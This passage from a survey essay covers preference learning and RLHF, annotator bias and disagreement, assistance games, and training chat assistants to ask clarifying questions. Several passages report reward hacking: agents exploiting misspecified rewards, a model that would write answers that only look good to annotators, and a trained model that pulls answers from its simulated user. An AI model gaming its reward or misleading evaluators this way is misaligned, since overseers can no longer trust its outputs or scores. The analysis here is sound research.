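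The manager's own utilities may already account for her colleagues, as many managers' do. She may like them, or want them awake at the meeting, and an assistant that understood her well would take this into account. But this protects her colleagues only from burdens that she knows about and minds imposing. An assistant to a manager who minds very little would give those burdens little weight.

Research on user intent mostly leaves these people out as well. Ram and colleagues chose to review only systems that act solely on the user's intent, so their review can't show how many systems account for anyone else. Still, none of their six features concerns whether carrying out the user's intent would burden another person. They do propose that future systems record when one intent conflicts with another, and designers could extend this to conflicts between people.

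### Who would set the weights

The obvious fix is to subtract the colleagues' burdens from the value of each option, as the last row of the table does. That row counts a colleague's inconvenience as heavily as the manager's. If a colleague's inconvenience has a weight *w* instead, Thursday is worth 1 − 0.8*w* and Tuesday is worth 0.7 − 0.2*w*. Thursday is the better choice only if *w* is below 0.5, meaning that a colleague's inconvenience counts for less than half as much as the manager's.

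The original calculation cannot supply this number. LookOut weighed one person's gain against the same person's loss, so the calculation required no scale for comparing people. Doubling all of the manager's values would not change decisions that concerned her alone, but Thursday would now be worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and Tuesday 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, so the two days would tie, where Tuesday had been clearly ahead. Once the sum includes other people's burdens, an arbitrary choice of units affects whose convenience counts for more.

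Somebody would have to make that decision, and every candidate has a drawback. The manager gains by setting the weight low. If the software company sets it, one default may apply in thousands of workplaces without anyone noticing. An employer might prefer weights that rise with seniority. The colleagues know their own burdens best, but if reporting a larger burden gets them a better hour, they have a reason to exaggerate. (Disagreement among the people who compare answers for preference learning raises a similar problem, which the next section takes up.)

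The assistant would also need to find out what the burdens are. A calendar may show a parent as free at the hour when she collects her child. The assistant would learn more by asking all four colleagues, but it would have to interrupt each of them.

Designers could avoid weighing some burdens by treating them as limits, as Tang and colleagues treated the user's permission. They might forbid the assistant to book anyone outside working hours without that person's agreement. This would protect the colleague in the distant time zone, however much the meeting was worth to the manager. But it wouldn't help the two who would lose their free afternoon, since both hours fall within their working day.

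People usually settle such questions by talking. In Suchman's account of conversation, participants decide who speaks and about what as they go along, and they respond to one another continuously. A colleague who hesitates over Thursday may lead the manager to suggest another day before anyone has objected. An assistant that just sends an invitation removes this opportunity. It could keep some of it by proposing both hours and waiting for replies before booking, which would give some initiative to people who aren't its users. A colleague could then rule out Thursday without giving it a numerical rating, though one who ruled out everything except her favorite hour would still get her way.

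## What learning from human preferences takes from these studies

An assistant that proposes two meeting times learns something about a colleague from the one she picks. *Preference learning* uses many such choices to infer what people value. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chat assistants. Annotators, usually paid workers, choose between two outputs at a time and may never use the finished product.

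### From choices to rewards

Suppose a developer wants a language model to explain medical test results clearly. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. An annotator reads both and records which is better.
3. The developer fits a *reward model*, a second program that gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices.
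4. The developer trains the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that score higher.

In the last step the reward model replaces the annotators, because training can involve far more answers than people could read.

The third step normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

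P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 predicts an even split, a difference of 1 in A's favor predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Fitting works backward from choices to scores, so if 73 out of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting scores differ by about 1. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

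Developers measure the fit with a *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. A choice assigned a probability of 73% adds 0.31, and one assigned 27% adds 1.31. Always predicting an even split gives a loss of 0.69 per choice, so a useful model has to average less than that.

### The experiments of 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this approach practical for large neural networks. The researchers showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare each pair. They could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. With 700 answers per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well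 as robots trained on the true reward. The researchers also used their own comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, in less than an hour.

Several design decisions in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concerned the person as much as the algorithm. People compared clips instead of scoring them because their comparisons were more consistent. The clips were long enough for people to understand what was happening. People also kept making comparisons during training, because agents that learned only from early answers could go badly wrong. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

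The system chose its questions by training several reward models and selecting the clips on which their predictions differed most, a form of active learning. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Christiano and colleagues thought that a system should ideally choose questions by their expected value of information, which Paek and Horvitz had calculated for spoken questions, but they left this to future work.

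An annotator can be less reliable than an oracle and still teach an agent more. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared its contractors with a simulated oracle that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On most of the Atari games, the agent often learned about as much from the contractors' answers as it did from 40% fewer oracle answers. But on one robot task the contractors taught better than the oracle, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that was standing upright. In the driving game Enduro, they rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, which helped the agent more than the game's own score did.

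Since 2017 developers have applied the method mainly to language models, and some now train a model directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. Annotators' work has also become more elaborate. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a process in which annotators score each of two answers on points such as factual grounding, safety and format before comparing them. They see reference notes and an analysis of what the searcher wanted, which the model in training has written. This gives them context but carries the same risk as showing labelers a program's guess. The Bradley-Terry formula has changed little, and researchers in 2026 still test alternatives against it as the standard.

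### Whether annotators behave like other teachers

The studies of interactive learning suggest an argument that preference learning distorts its data by treating people as passive labelers, which they are not, and that developers should therefore redesign the interaction.

Most of the evidence that people aren't passive labelers comes from studies in which they taught a robot or program and could watch it learn. Preference annotators rarely see the model change and don't choose the examples. Like other paid labelers, they have less reason to resent the questions than the people who taught the robot Simon, and fewer ways to control the teaching.

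Even so, annotators can try to teach. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their answers would shape a learning system often adjusted them, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm. Similarly, Sophie's players praised a bowl to suggest picking it up.

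Annotators also vary in how they read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes a dataset that records their reading behavior as they compare answers. Re-reading was associated with more agreement between annotators, while longer reading paths and looping back were associated with more disagreement. Reading less of an answer was not associated with more disagreement, so carelessness alone does not explain why annotators differ. But agreement doesn't show that they read carefully, because annotators who all skip the same false sentence can all make the same wrong choice.

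An annotator who won't use the product has to guess what the person asking a question wanted. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead proposes collecting comparisons from ordinary users of language models, with built-in checks on quality. Users know what they wanted, but they came for an answer, not to label data. So the findings that a system's questions can annoy people probably apply more to them than to paid annotators.

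### What the formula assumes about people

Preference learning doesn't quite treat people as oracles, because the Bradley-Terry formula allows them to contradict themselves. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This assumption lowers the predicted 73% to 71% and caps predictions at 95%, however large the difference in scores.

The formula assumes that all annotators share one scale of values, that this scale doesn't change over time, and that errors depend only on how close the two outputs are on that scale. Annotators also can't say why they chose an output, or that they would have preferred a third.

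Inconsistency alone is therefore weak evidence against the formula. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their choices after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Someone who picks their usual favorite 80% of the time would agree with themselves in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of repeated comparisons. In the formula, an 80% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4, so the result is what one would expect from moderately close pairs. Choices marked "slightly better" were also less consistent, as the formula predicts, and the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

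Studies of *choice blindness* are harder to reconcile with stable values. In these experiments, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the option they rejected, and many people don't notice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators also failed to detect swapped preferences. Training reward models on the resulting unstable labels did not visibly change their scores on standard evaluation metrics, so a developer who watched only those metrics would have missed the problem.

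### Noise, bias and disagreement

Large samples can correct many random errors. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better answer, a majority of 101 annotators will be right about 98% of the time. But adding annotators doesn't correct a bias they all share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists several such biases, including preferences for longer answers and for fluent ones that are wrong. Suppose an accurate answer deserves a score 0.3 higher than an inaccurate one, but the inaccurate answer is longer and the annotators' shared preference for length adds 0.5 to its score. Annotators will then choose the accurate answer only 45% of the time, and collecting more comparisons will only make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

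Random errors can also do harm if they are more common on some questions than others. If half the annotators guess on medical questions because they can't check the facts, a true score difference of 1 will look like 0.47. The ranking stays correct, but training will put too little weight on medical accuracy compared with qualities that annotators can judge easily, such as tone.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned systematically in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The reversals are hard to interpret on their own, because removing anyone from a small panel can change a close vote. The people removed may also have held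 different views from the rest, in which case the filter removed opinions along with errors. But the size of the shift shows that a developer's choice of whose answers to keep can change what a model learns about harm.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some answers don't express a preference, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion or form one on the spot. Something similar happened to the labelers who had to decide what "about cats" meant. Ghafouri and colleagues want researchers to check whether answers are preferences before working out how to combine them. This seems right for questions about values, but an annotator who forms an opinion while carefully comparing two explanations of a blood test may still provide useful information.

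Annotators can disagree without any of them making a mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement can reflect ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation or different values. Suppose 70% of people always want a short answer and 30% always want a detailed one. The formula represents them as one person who is unsure and gives short answers a score 0.85 higher. A model trained to maximize the score will write short answers for everyone.

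As with the manager's meeting, someone has to decide how much each person's wishes count. If a developer pools all the comparisons, an annotator who makes 2,000 of them has 20 times the influence of one who makes 100, so influence depends on work schedules even if nobody intended this. Pooling also gives someone who barely cares about the difference between two answers the same weight as someone who cares a great deal.

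One way developers have handled disagreement is to remove the samples that annotators disagree about. For the *Omni-Reward* dataset, a small group of PhD students compared outputs according to written criteria, and the researchers removed the 15% of samples on which the students reached no consensus (*Omni-Reward*, 2025). The students' agreement was 0.701 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing contested samples makes sense if the question has a correct answer, but otherwise it hides the cases where users would disagree.

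*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels but keeps differences of degree, such as when one annotator rates a pair of answers "good" and "normal" and another rates them "good" and "bad". *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the share of annotators who chose each answer and has the reward model predict a spread as well as an average. A wide spread can indicate to a developer that one answer may not suit everybody, but it doesn't identify who wants which answer.

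### Choosing by results or by decisions

People may also choose between outputs for reasons that the standard method leaves out. When annotators compare clips of an agent, this method assumes that they prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the agent's decisions were. In one of their examples, a car speeds toward a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has more reward so far, but most people would probably say the second car did better.

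They measure the quality of decisions by *regret*, which is how much worse a clip leaves the agent than the best possible behavior would have. If nothing in the task depends on chance,

regret = best total available at the start − (reward collected in the clip + best total available at the end)

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move and gains 50 on the move that reaches its destination. From six moves away, the best possible total is 45. A van that drives three moves toward the destination collects −3 and can still earn 48, so its regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0. A van that drives three moves away also collects −3 but can then earn only 42, so its regret is 6. The standard method predicts people will choose each clip half the time, while the regret model predicts they will almost always choose the van driving toward the destination.

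Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game like this one on Mechanical Turk and collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. Both models predicted the choices better than even odds would, which give a loss of 0.69. The model based on reward collected had a loss of 0.62, and the one based on regret had a loss of 0.57. This modest improvement mattered when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model more often produced an agent that played nearly perfectly, while with about 180 or more, both models always did.

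Those results somewhat overstate how well the standard model works, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the choices specifically to help it. Without these choices, its agents did worse than agents moving at random. Large samples could therefore make up for a wrong model of how people choose, but only if they included suitable comparisons.

Another weakness of the standard model is that adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change its predictions about clips of equal length, because the additions cancel. If the true reward is −1 per step, a reward model that gives +1 per step can fit the choices just as well. But an agent trained on that reward model will avoid the destination to keep collecting points, as Knox and Stone's robots did when trainers praised too freely. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing episodes of varying length, though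 the reason they gave was that the end of an episode reveals information about the task.

These differences matter less for chat assistants, because an annotator usually compares two complete answers and each answer counts as a single step. They should matter more for an agent on a long task, if annotators have to judge whether the task is going well after seeing only part of the agent's work.

### Changing the question instead of the formula

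Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the formula and tried to make people's choices fit it. They used the same kind of delivery game and aimed for choices based either on reward collected or on regret. Some participants saw the relevant number beside each clip, and others learned to work it out themselves. For a third group, the researchers changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

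| Change | Shift toward reward collected | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Significant | Significant |
| Train people to work it out | Significant | Significant |
| Train people on one game, then use another | Significant | None |
| Reword the question | Small but significant | Not significant |

Showing the number had a clear effect but isn't practical, because a developer who already knew the rewards would not need to learn them. Training worked in the game people had practiced. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out before they reached the new game, and participants' reports about their focus support this. Rewording the question takes much less effort, but there were only nine people in each group. In a version of the game with random events, a new question did not significantly shift people's preferences toward the intended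 model, but did significantly shift them toward another. A better fit between preferences and the model didn't always improve the learned rewards. After people learned to choose by reward collected, the standard method learned worse rewards from their choices, which the researchers attribute to weaknesses in the method.

The researchers say they changed how people expressed their preferences but not what they valued. They could separate the two because they had taught everyone the point values beforehand. With a chat assistant, nobody knows the underlying values, and "Which answer reasons better?" may be a different question from "Which answer would you rather receive?" Bannon criticized human factors for treating people as components, and training people to suit an algorithm comes close to that. However, every question has to be worded somehow, and an untested wording may still influence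 people even if nobody designed it to.

Giving annotators better information seems more promising. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labeled three similar sets of comparisons, and the paper measures how much each set improved a reward model.

| What annotators had | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| The same, with guidelines and a description of what the user probably wanted | 1.1 points |
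| The full process, including search engines and language models | 3.2 points |

The full process produced eight times the gain of the simplest one, so the annotation conditions mattered a great deal here. But annotators who consult a language model may pass on opinions from its output, so a higher score doesn't show how much of the gain came from their own judgment.

Asking annotators for reasons has less certain benefits. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three people compared agents' behavior without knowing how each agent had been trained. Adding reasons to the training raised an agent's preference rate from 33.1% to 65.4%. But adding a regularization term, a mathematical constraint on the reward model, raised it to 68.3% without any reasons, and using both gave 67.2%. The experiment therefore supports collecting reasons only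 when a simpler technical fix isn't available. Choice blindness is another reason for caution, since people who don't notice that their choice has been swapped might also give reasons for an answer they rejected.

These results support redesigning the interaction, but they don't show that the existing data are useless. Christiano and colleagues' agents learned complex behavior from quick answers by people who knew little about the task. The case for redesign is strongest where annotators share a bias or can't check what they are judging, because more data of the same kind would not help.

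### What preference researchers borrowed

Preference researchers borrowed more from interactive learning's algorithms than from its findings about people. Christiano and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's TAMER and MacGlashan and colleagues' work on feedback, and explain why they needed a different approach. TAMER had handled much simpler tasks, and MacGlashan's agents learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which isn't feasible for games that take thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues don't cite the studies of Sophie or Simon, or Amershi and colleagues' review. They may have known the work, but nothing in the paper suggests they used it.

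Knox is the clearest direct link between the two lines of research. He developed TAMER with Stone, co-wrote Amershi and colleagues' review, and later led the study of regret, which Stone also co-wrote. The regret study returns to a question from the earlier work about what people mean by the feedback they give.

Many recent critics reached similar conclusions by drawing on other sources. Ghafouri and colleagues rely on sixty years of behavioral research on how people answer questions, *Aligning to Illusions* builds on psychological studies of choice blindness, and *Hidden Consensus* cites earlier work on labeling language data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe preference modeling as a kind of survey design. Outside Knox's work, preference researchers seem mostly to have found these problems independently. That independence, along with the different methods and participants, makes the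 general finding more credible.

### Assistance games

RLHF normally separates learning what people want from acting on it. *Assistance games* combine the two, as mixed-initiative systems do. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues' *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but the robot doesn't initially know what it is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces assistance games to Fern and colleagues and cites later work by Shah and colleagues.

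*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the game in three steps. The person and the assistant start with the same probabilities for what the reward might be. The person then learns the actual reward. Finally, both act to maximize it, and the assistant updates its probabilities as it watches the person act.

LookOut's choice between acting, asking and waiting is like a very short game of this kind. In a longer game, asking is also one action among others, so the assistant can decide whether to ask based on what it is about to do. Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether its user prefers to meet a colleague on Tuesday or Thursday. If the colleague is away on Thursday, the assistant doesn't need to ask. A system that learned her preferences in a separate stage might ask her about the day anyway. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of this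 framework, in which the person can act only by stating preferences.

The framework also gives the person a reason to teach. Suppose a user needs five steps to book a meeting alone. If she adds a step by clicking on Tuesday first, the assistant can work out the rest and take over three of her steps, leaving her with only three. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best behavior for someone acting alone isn't best in such a game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved larger versions, in which the simulated person began to teach and the robot did better by interpreting her actions as teaching. Sophie's original algorithm could not interpret its players' hints this way.

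*AssistanceZero* also argues that these games remove incentives for deception. Under RLHF, a model can score well by writing an answer that only looks good to an annotator. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on the person's actual goal, so a misleading answer doesn't increase it. But the assistant has to infer that goal from what the person does, and if its model of the person is wrong, it can do the wrong thing while appearing to follow the evidence.

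Studies of real users call into question several assumptions of the basic game: that the person knows exactly what she wants from the start, that her goal stays fixed, and that nobody else's goals count. The assistant also needs a model of how her goals lead to her actions, and early versions assumed that she acts rationally. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that an efficient solution might be for the person to transmit her reward function to the assistant for both to act on. Real people can't do this, and much of the research on interactive learning is about how they communicate their goals instead.

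Researchers have relaxed these assumptions one at a time. Malik and colleagues found a faster way to solve the game that doesn't require the person to be fully rational, though she must still know the reward. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different goals. Each person has a reason to mislead the robot, just as the colleagues in the earlier example had a reason to exaggerate how badly Thursday suited them. But if people have to show their preferences through choices that affect their own rewards, misleading the robot lowers those rewards, so they may be less tempted to do it.

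Scale has been another obstacle. Earlier experiments typically used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* works with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers a person and an assistant who start without a shared language and have to learn to communicate over repeated interactions. Its efficient algorithms guarantee, in the long run, about 63% of the reward that the best pair of strategies would earn. Most computer scientists believe a conjecture that implies no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

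The assumption that people know what they want may be the hardest to give up. *The assistive multi-armed bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still discovering which options she likes. Her early choices are partly experiments, so a robot that treats them as settled preferences can steer her toward the wrong option. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that tries to increase the person's influence over what happens next instead of guessing her goal. It outperformed earlier methods on synthetic tests. This approach could suit someone who hasn't decided what she wants, but a manager who hands over her scheduling may care more about getting the meeting booked than about controlling how it happens.

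## When a language-model assistant should ask before it answers

A manager types "book the usual room for Thursday" into a chat assistant. The assistant has to work out which room she means, and perhaps which Thursday, but unlike LookOut it doesn't have to guess whether she wants help. It can book a room, ask a clarifying question, or wait.

Suppose a manager mostly uses two rooms, a small one for her team and a large one for clients, and seven of her last ten Thursday bookings were for the small one. In this invented example, the right room is worth 1, the wrong room is worth 0 because nobody notices until the clients arrive, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Booking the small room at once is worth 0.7 and asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If its reply names the room and she can switch with one click, a wrong booking might be worth 0.8. Booking at once is then worth 0.7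 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, so the assistant should book. Waiting could be better still if a client will confirm this afternoon whether he is coming. If there is a 97% chance that both rooms will still be free then, waiting is worth 0.97, and the manager doesn't have to answer anything.

The assistant also has to choose what to ask. When a wrong booking is worth 0, asking about the room can improve the result by 0.3. If the assistant is 95% sure that she means this Thursday, asking about the date can improve it by only 0.05, which is too little to justify bothering her.

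LookOut's designers gave it in advance one goal to look for, a classifier to estimate the probability that the user had that goal, default utilities and one question to ask. A language model has to produce its own list of what "the usual room" could mean, a probability for each meaning, an estimate of the harm from choosing the wrong room, and a question whose answer would show which meaning the user intended.

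LookOut could also see the mailbox and the calendar. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (Kunkel and Doosthosseini, 2026) points out that a chat model usually sees only the current conversation and a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Neither contains the past bookings that the word "usual" refers to, so the assistant can only ask or guess unless it has access to the booking records.

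### Why assistants guess

Many assistants guess instead of asking. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) found in *CollabLLM* that OpenAI's GPT-4o asked a clarifying question in response to only 15% of ambiguous questions. They blame the models' training. RLHF mostly rewards single replies, and a question looks less helpful than a complete answer. An annotator comparing two replies to the manager would see a confirmed booking next to a question, and would never learn that the clients arrived to find the room too small.

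In one example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A supplies code that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user hadn't requested. Reply B asks about the user's preferences first. A language model used to rate helpfulness scored A higher. Both replies scored zero for task success, because A's code was wrong and B contained no code. But when Wu and colleagues simulated the next two or three turns and scored the whole exchange, B scored much higher.

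They also trained one model to help write documents, using different rewards. Rewards based on the immediate reply led to worse documents and less efficient conversations than rewards based on how the conversation would continue, even when both used the same measures of success, efficiency and engagement. Those two rewards differed in no other way, so this is good evidence that looking ahead matters. But the experiment used a single small model, and it can't show that single-reply rewards made GPT-4o guess.

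*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) changes the annotators' task so that they judge a clarifying question by whether the final answer it leads to matches what they had in mind. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer ranks higher, which discourages needless questions.

Other causes could produce the same habit. Developers mostly test models on complete requests in a single message, so choosing the model with the best scores doesn't reward good questions. The habit is also partly a default that instructions can change. When Wu and colleagues told an ordinary model to ask questions, its documents improved slightly, although it also asked unnecessary questions.

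Sometimes an assistant should guess rather than ask. After training on whole conversations, Wu and colleagues' model asked about 53% of the ambiguous questions, but it also asked about 28% of the clear ones, compared with GPT-4o's 4% of clear ones. If all errors count equally, the trained model does better overall than GPT-4o only when more than 38% of questions are ambiguous. If answering an ambiguous question without asking is five times as bad as asking a needless question, the threshold falls to 11%. To judge whether a model asks too little, a developer therefore needs to know how often its users are unclear and how much harm a wrong guess does.

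### When the details arrive one at a time

Guessing would do less harm if models recovered once users supplied the missing details. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested whether they do, using 600 requests from existing benchmarks. The tasks were writing code, database queries and software commands, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables, and summarizing documents.

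The researchers split each request into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first piece is only the question of how long it will be before he is ready, and the last is the melting. A model that answers before learning about the melting might say three hours, but the correct answer is five. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers gave 15 models each request both whole and in pieces, ten times each way.

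Every model did worse on every task when the request came in pieces over several turns, with an average drop of 39%. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on arithmetic. (The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, but the scores in its results don't average 90%.) When the models received all the pieces in one message, they scored 95% of what they had scored on the original requests, so the drop came from spreading the request over several turns rather than from rewording it.

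Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best attempts at a request got only 16% worse, while the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to offer a complete answer too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on that answer. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, did no better. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

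In a further test, the simulated user repeated every detail in a final message, and GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%. When the model received the same details in one message with no conversation before it, it scored 91%. The model had the same information in both cases, so the earlier conversation probably accounts for most of the remaining 14 points. Someone whose conversation has gone wrong may do better to start a new one and put everything in the first message.

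The size of the loss is uncertain because the user was simulated. Laban and Hayashi think they underestimated it, because their conversations always ended with enough information to solve the task and real ones may not. However, a real person who saw a wrong answer might object or start again, while the simulated user only revealed the next piece of information.

The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may lose less. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that the models could do the tasks but misunderstood what the user meant. According to *SeDT* (2026), their method rebuilds a single complete instruction from the conversation before a model starts on the task. They report that this significantly reduces the loss in a range of models, which fits Laban and Hayashi's finding that models do well with one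 complete message. But rebuilding the instruction can't supply a detail the user never mentioned, so the assistant would still have to ask for it.

### Three ways to train a model to ask

Wu and colleagues also proposed a remedy for the problem they diagnosed, and two groups have since tried others. In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a model to interrupt its own reasoning with questions, which they call Proactive Interactive Reasoning (PIR). In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) train a model to make good use of a limited number of questions. All three groups had a language model play the user during training because practicing on real people would take far too long.

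| | What training rewards | Who plays the user |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Success and engagement over the whole conversation, minus a penalty for length | GPT-4o-mini |
| Chen and colleagues | A correct final answer, with a bonus for asking a few helpful questions | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | The share of missing details that the assistant recovers | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |

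To score a reply, Wu and colleagues simulate several ways the conversation could continue, score each conversation as a whole, and average the scores. About seven in ten of these conversations would end well if the assistant guessed the manager's room, and nearly all would if it asked. The average therefore approximates Horvitz's expected utility without anyone having to specify a probability. Someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize length, which partly determines how readily the model asks.

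The trained model solved 16.5% of hard math problems, compared with 12.5% for the same model when the researchers only told it to ask questions. On coding problems, it passed 13%, compared with 11%. Wu and colleagues report these as relative gains of 32% and 18%, but both models failed most of the problems.

PIR training has two stages. Chen and colleagues first took examples of a model's reasoning and found the sentences where its word predictions were least certain. GPT-4o-mini added a question and a reply at those points, and a second model was trained to imitate the result. This stage alone made the second model worse at math. In the next stage, that model practiced with a simulated user and was rewarded for correct answers. The reward could as much as double if the model had asked questions first, depending on how helpful a separate model rated them and how few there were.

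With PIR, the model reached 32.7% accuracy on math problems, 9.8 points above the best competing method's 22.9%. The 32.7% is wrongly presented in the abstract as the size of the improvement ("up to 32.70% higher accuracy"). On coding problems, the pass rate rose from 19.7% to 22.9%. PIR also scored well on editing documents, but a version that never consulted the user scored almost the same, so the user's answers can't explain much of that result.

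The reward has a flaw that may explain some of the model's behavior. A correct answer after a clarifying question always earns at least as much as a correct answer without one, even if the request was clear. The bonus shrinks with each further question and with a low helpfulness rating, but the basic score stays the same. The trained model asked for clarification on 29% of clear questions.

The work on limited questions draws on Horvitz's principles. Pattie Maes, who had argued for agents in the 1997 debate, co-wrote it. The researchers started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description for an image generator.

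Pranav M R and colleagues judge questions by their value of information, as Paek and Horvitz did, but they reward the assistant only at the end, for all the details it recovered. The assistant can therefore learn to ask for details that are useful only together, which a system that chooses one question at a time can miss.

When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Training made almost no difference when the assistant couldn't ask anything, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. When the assistant could choose how many questions to ask, it usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

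### The oracle returns

The people who taught the robot Simon got tired of its questions and lost track of the lesson, but the simulated users in these studies rarely do either. They are much like the oracle in active learning, except that they answer in sentences. They respond immediately, and they know what they want because the researchers have told them.

Before PIR training, the model answered about 20% of trivia questions correctly. After training, it scored 26% when Llama played the user and 46% when GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini could answer 81% by itself, and the most likely explanation is that the model was getting answers from the simulated user. A real person who asks a trivia question can't supply the answer.

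Pranav M R and colleagues made some of their simulated users impatient. These users could stop answering at any point, and became more likely to stop as the conversation went on. Training with them gave no clear advantage, even when the assistant later faced impatient users. Their impatience didn't depend on how good the questions were, though a real person's probably would, and none of the simulated users ever changed their minds.

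All three groups also tested their models with people. Pranav M R and colleagues preregistered their study, publishing their plan before they collected data. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to get an image generator to reproduce a photograph. The final images matched the photographs better with the trained assistant than with the untrained one. Participants also answered an average of 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. However, each question was about 21 words longer, so they read and wrote more in total.

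The study shows that skills learned from simulated users can carry over to people, but it does not answer two parts of the objection. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew what they wanted. The assistant also asked a question on every turn until the person stopped it, so the study tested what to ask but not whether to ask.

Wu and colleagues came closer to testing people with unsettled goals. They had 201 people on Mechanical Turk write a blog post, a story or a personal statement, starting from a rough idea. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original one. One person praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of", which suggests that a question can help someone form a goal as well as state it. But everyone had to continue for at least eight turns,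 so nobody could take the first draft and leave, as many chat assistant users might prefer.

Chen and colleagues' test is the least informative. Eight members of their research group compared PIR with two other models on math problems that lacked a necessary fact. They preferred PIR to a similar reasoning model 52% of the time and preferred that model 20% of the time. The rest were ties. Because every problem lacked a fact, the test couldn't show how annoying PIR's needless questions would be.

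### Remembering how someone wants to be asked

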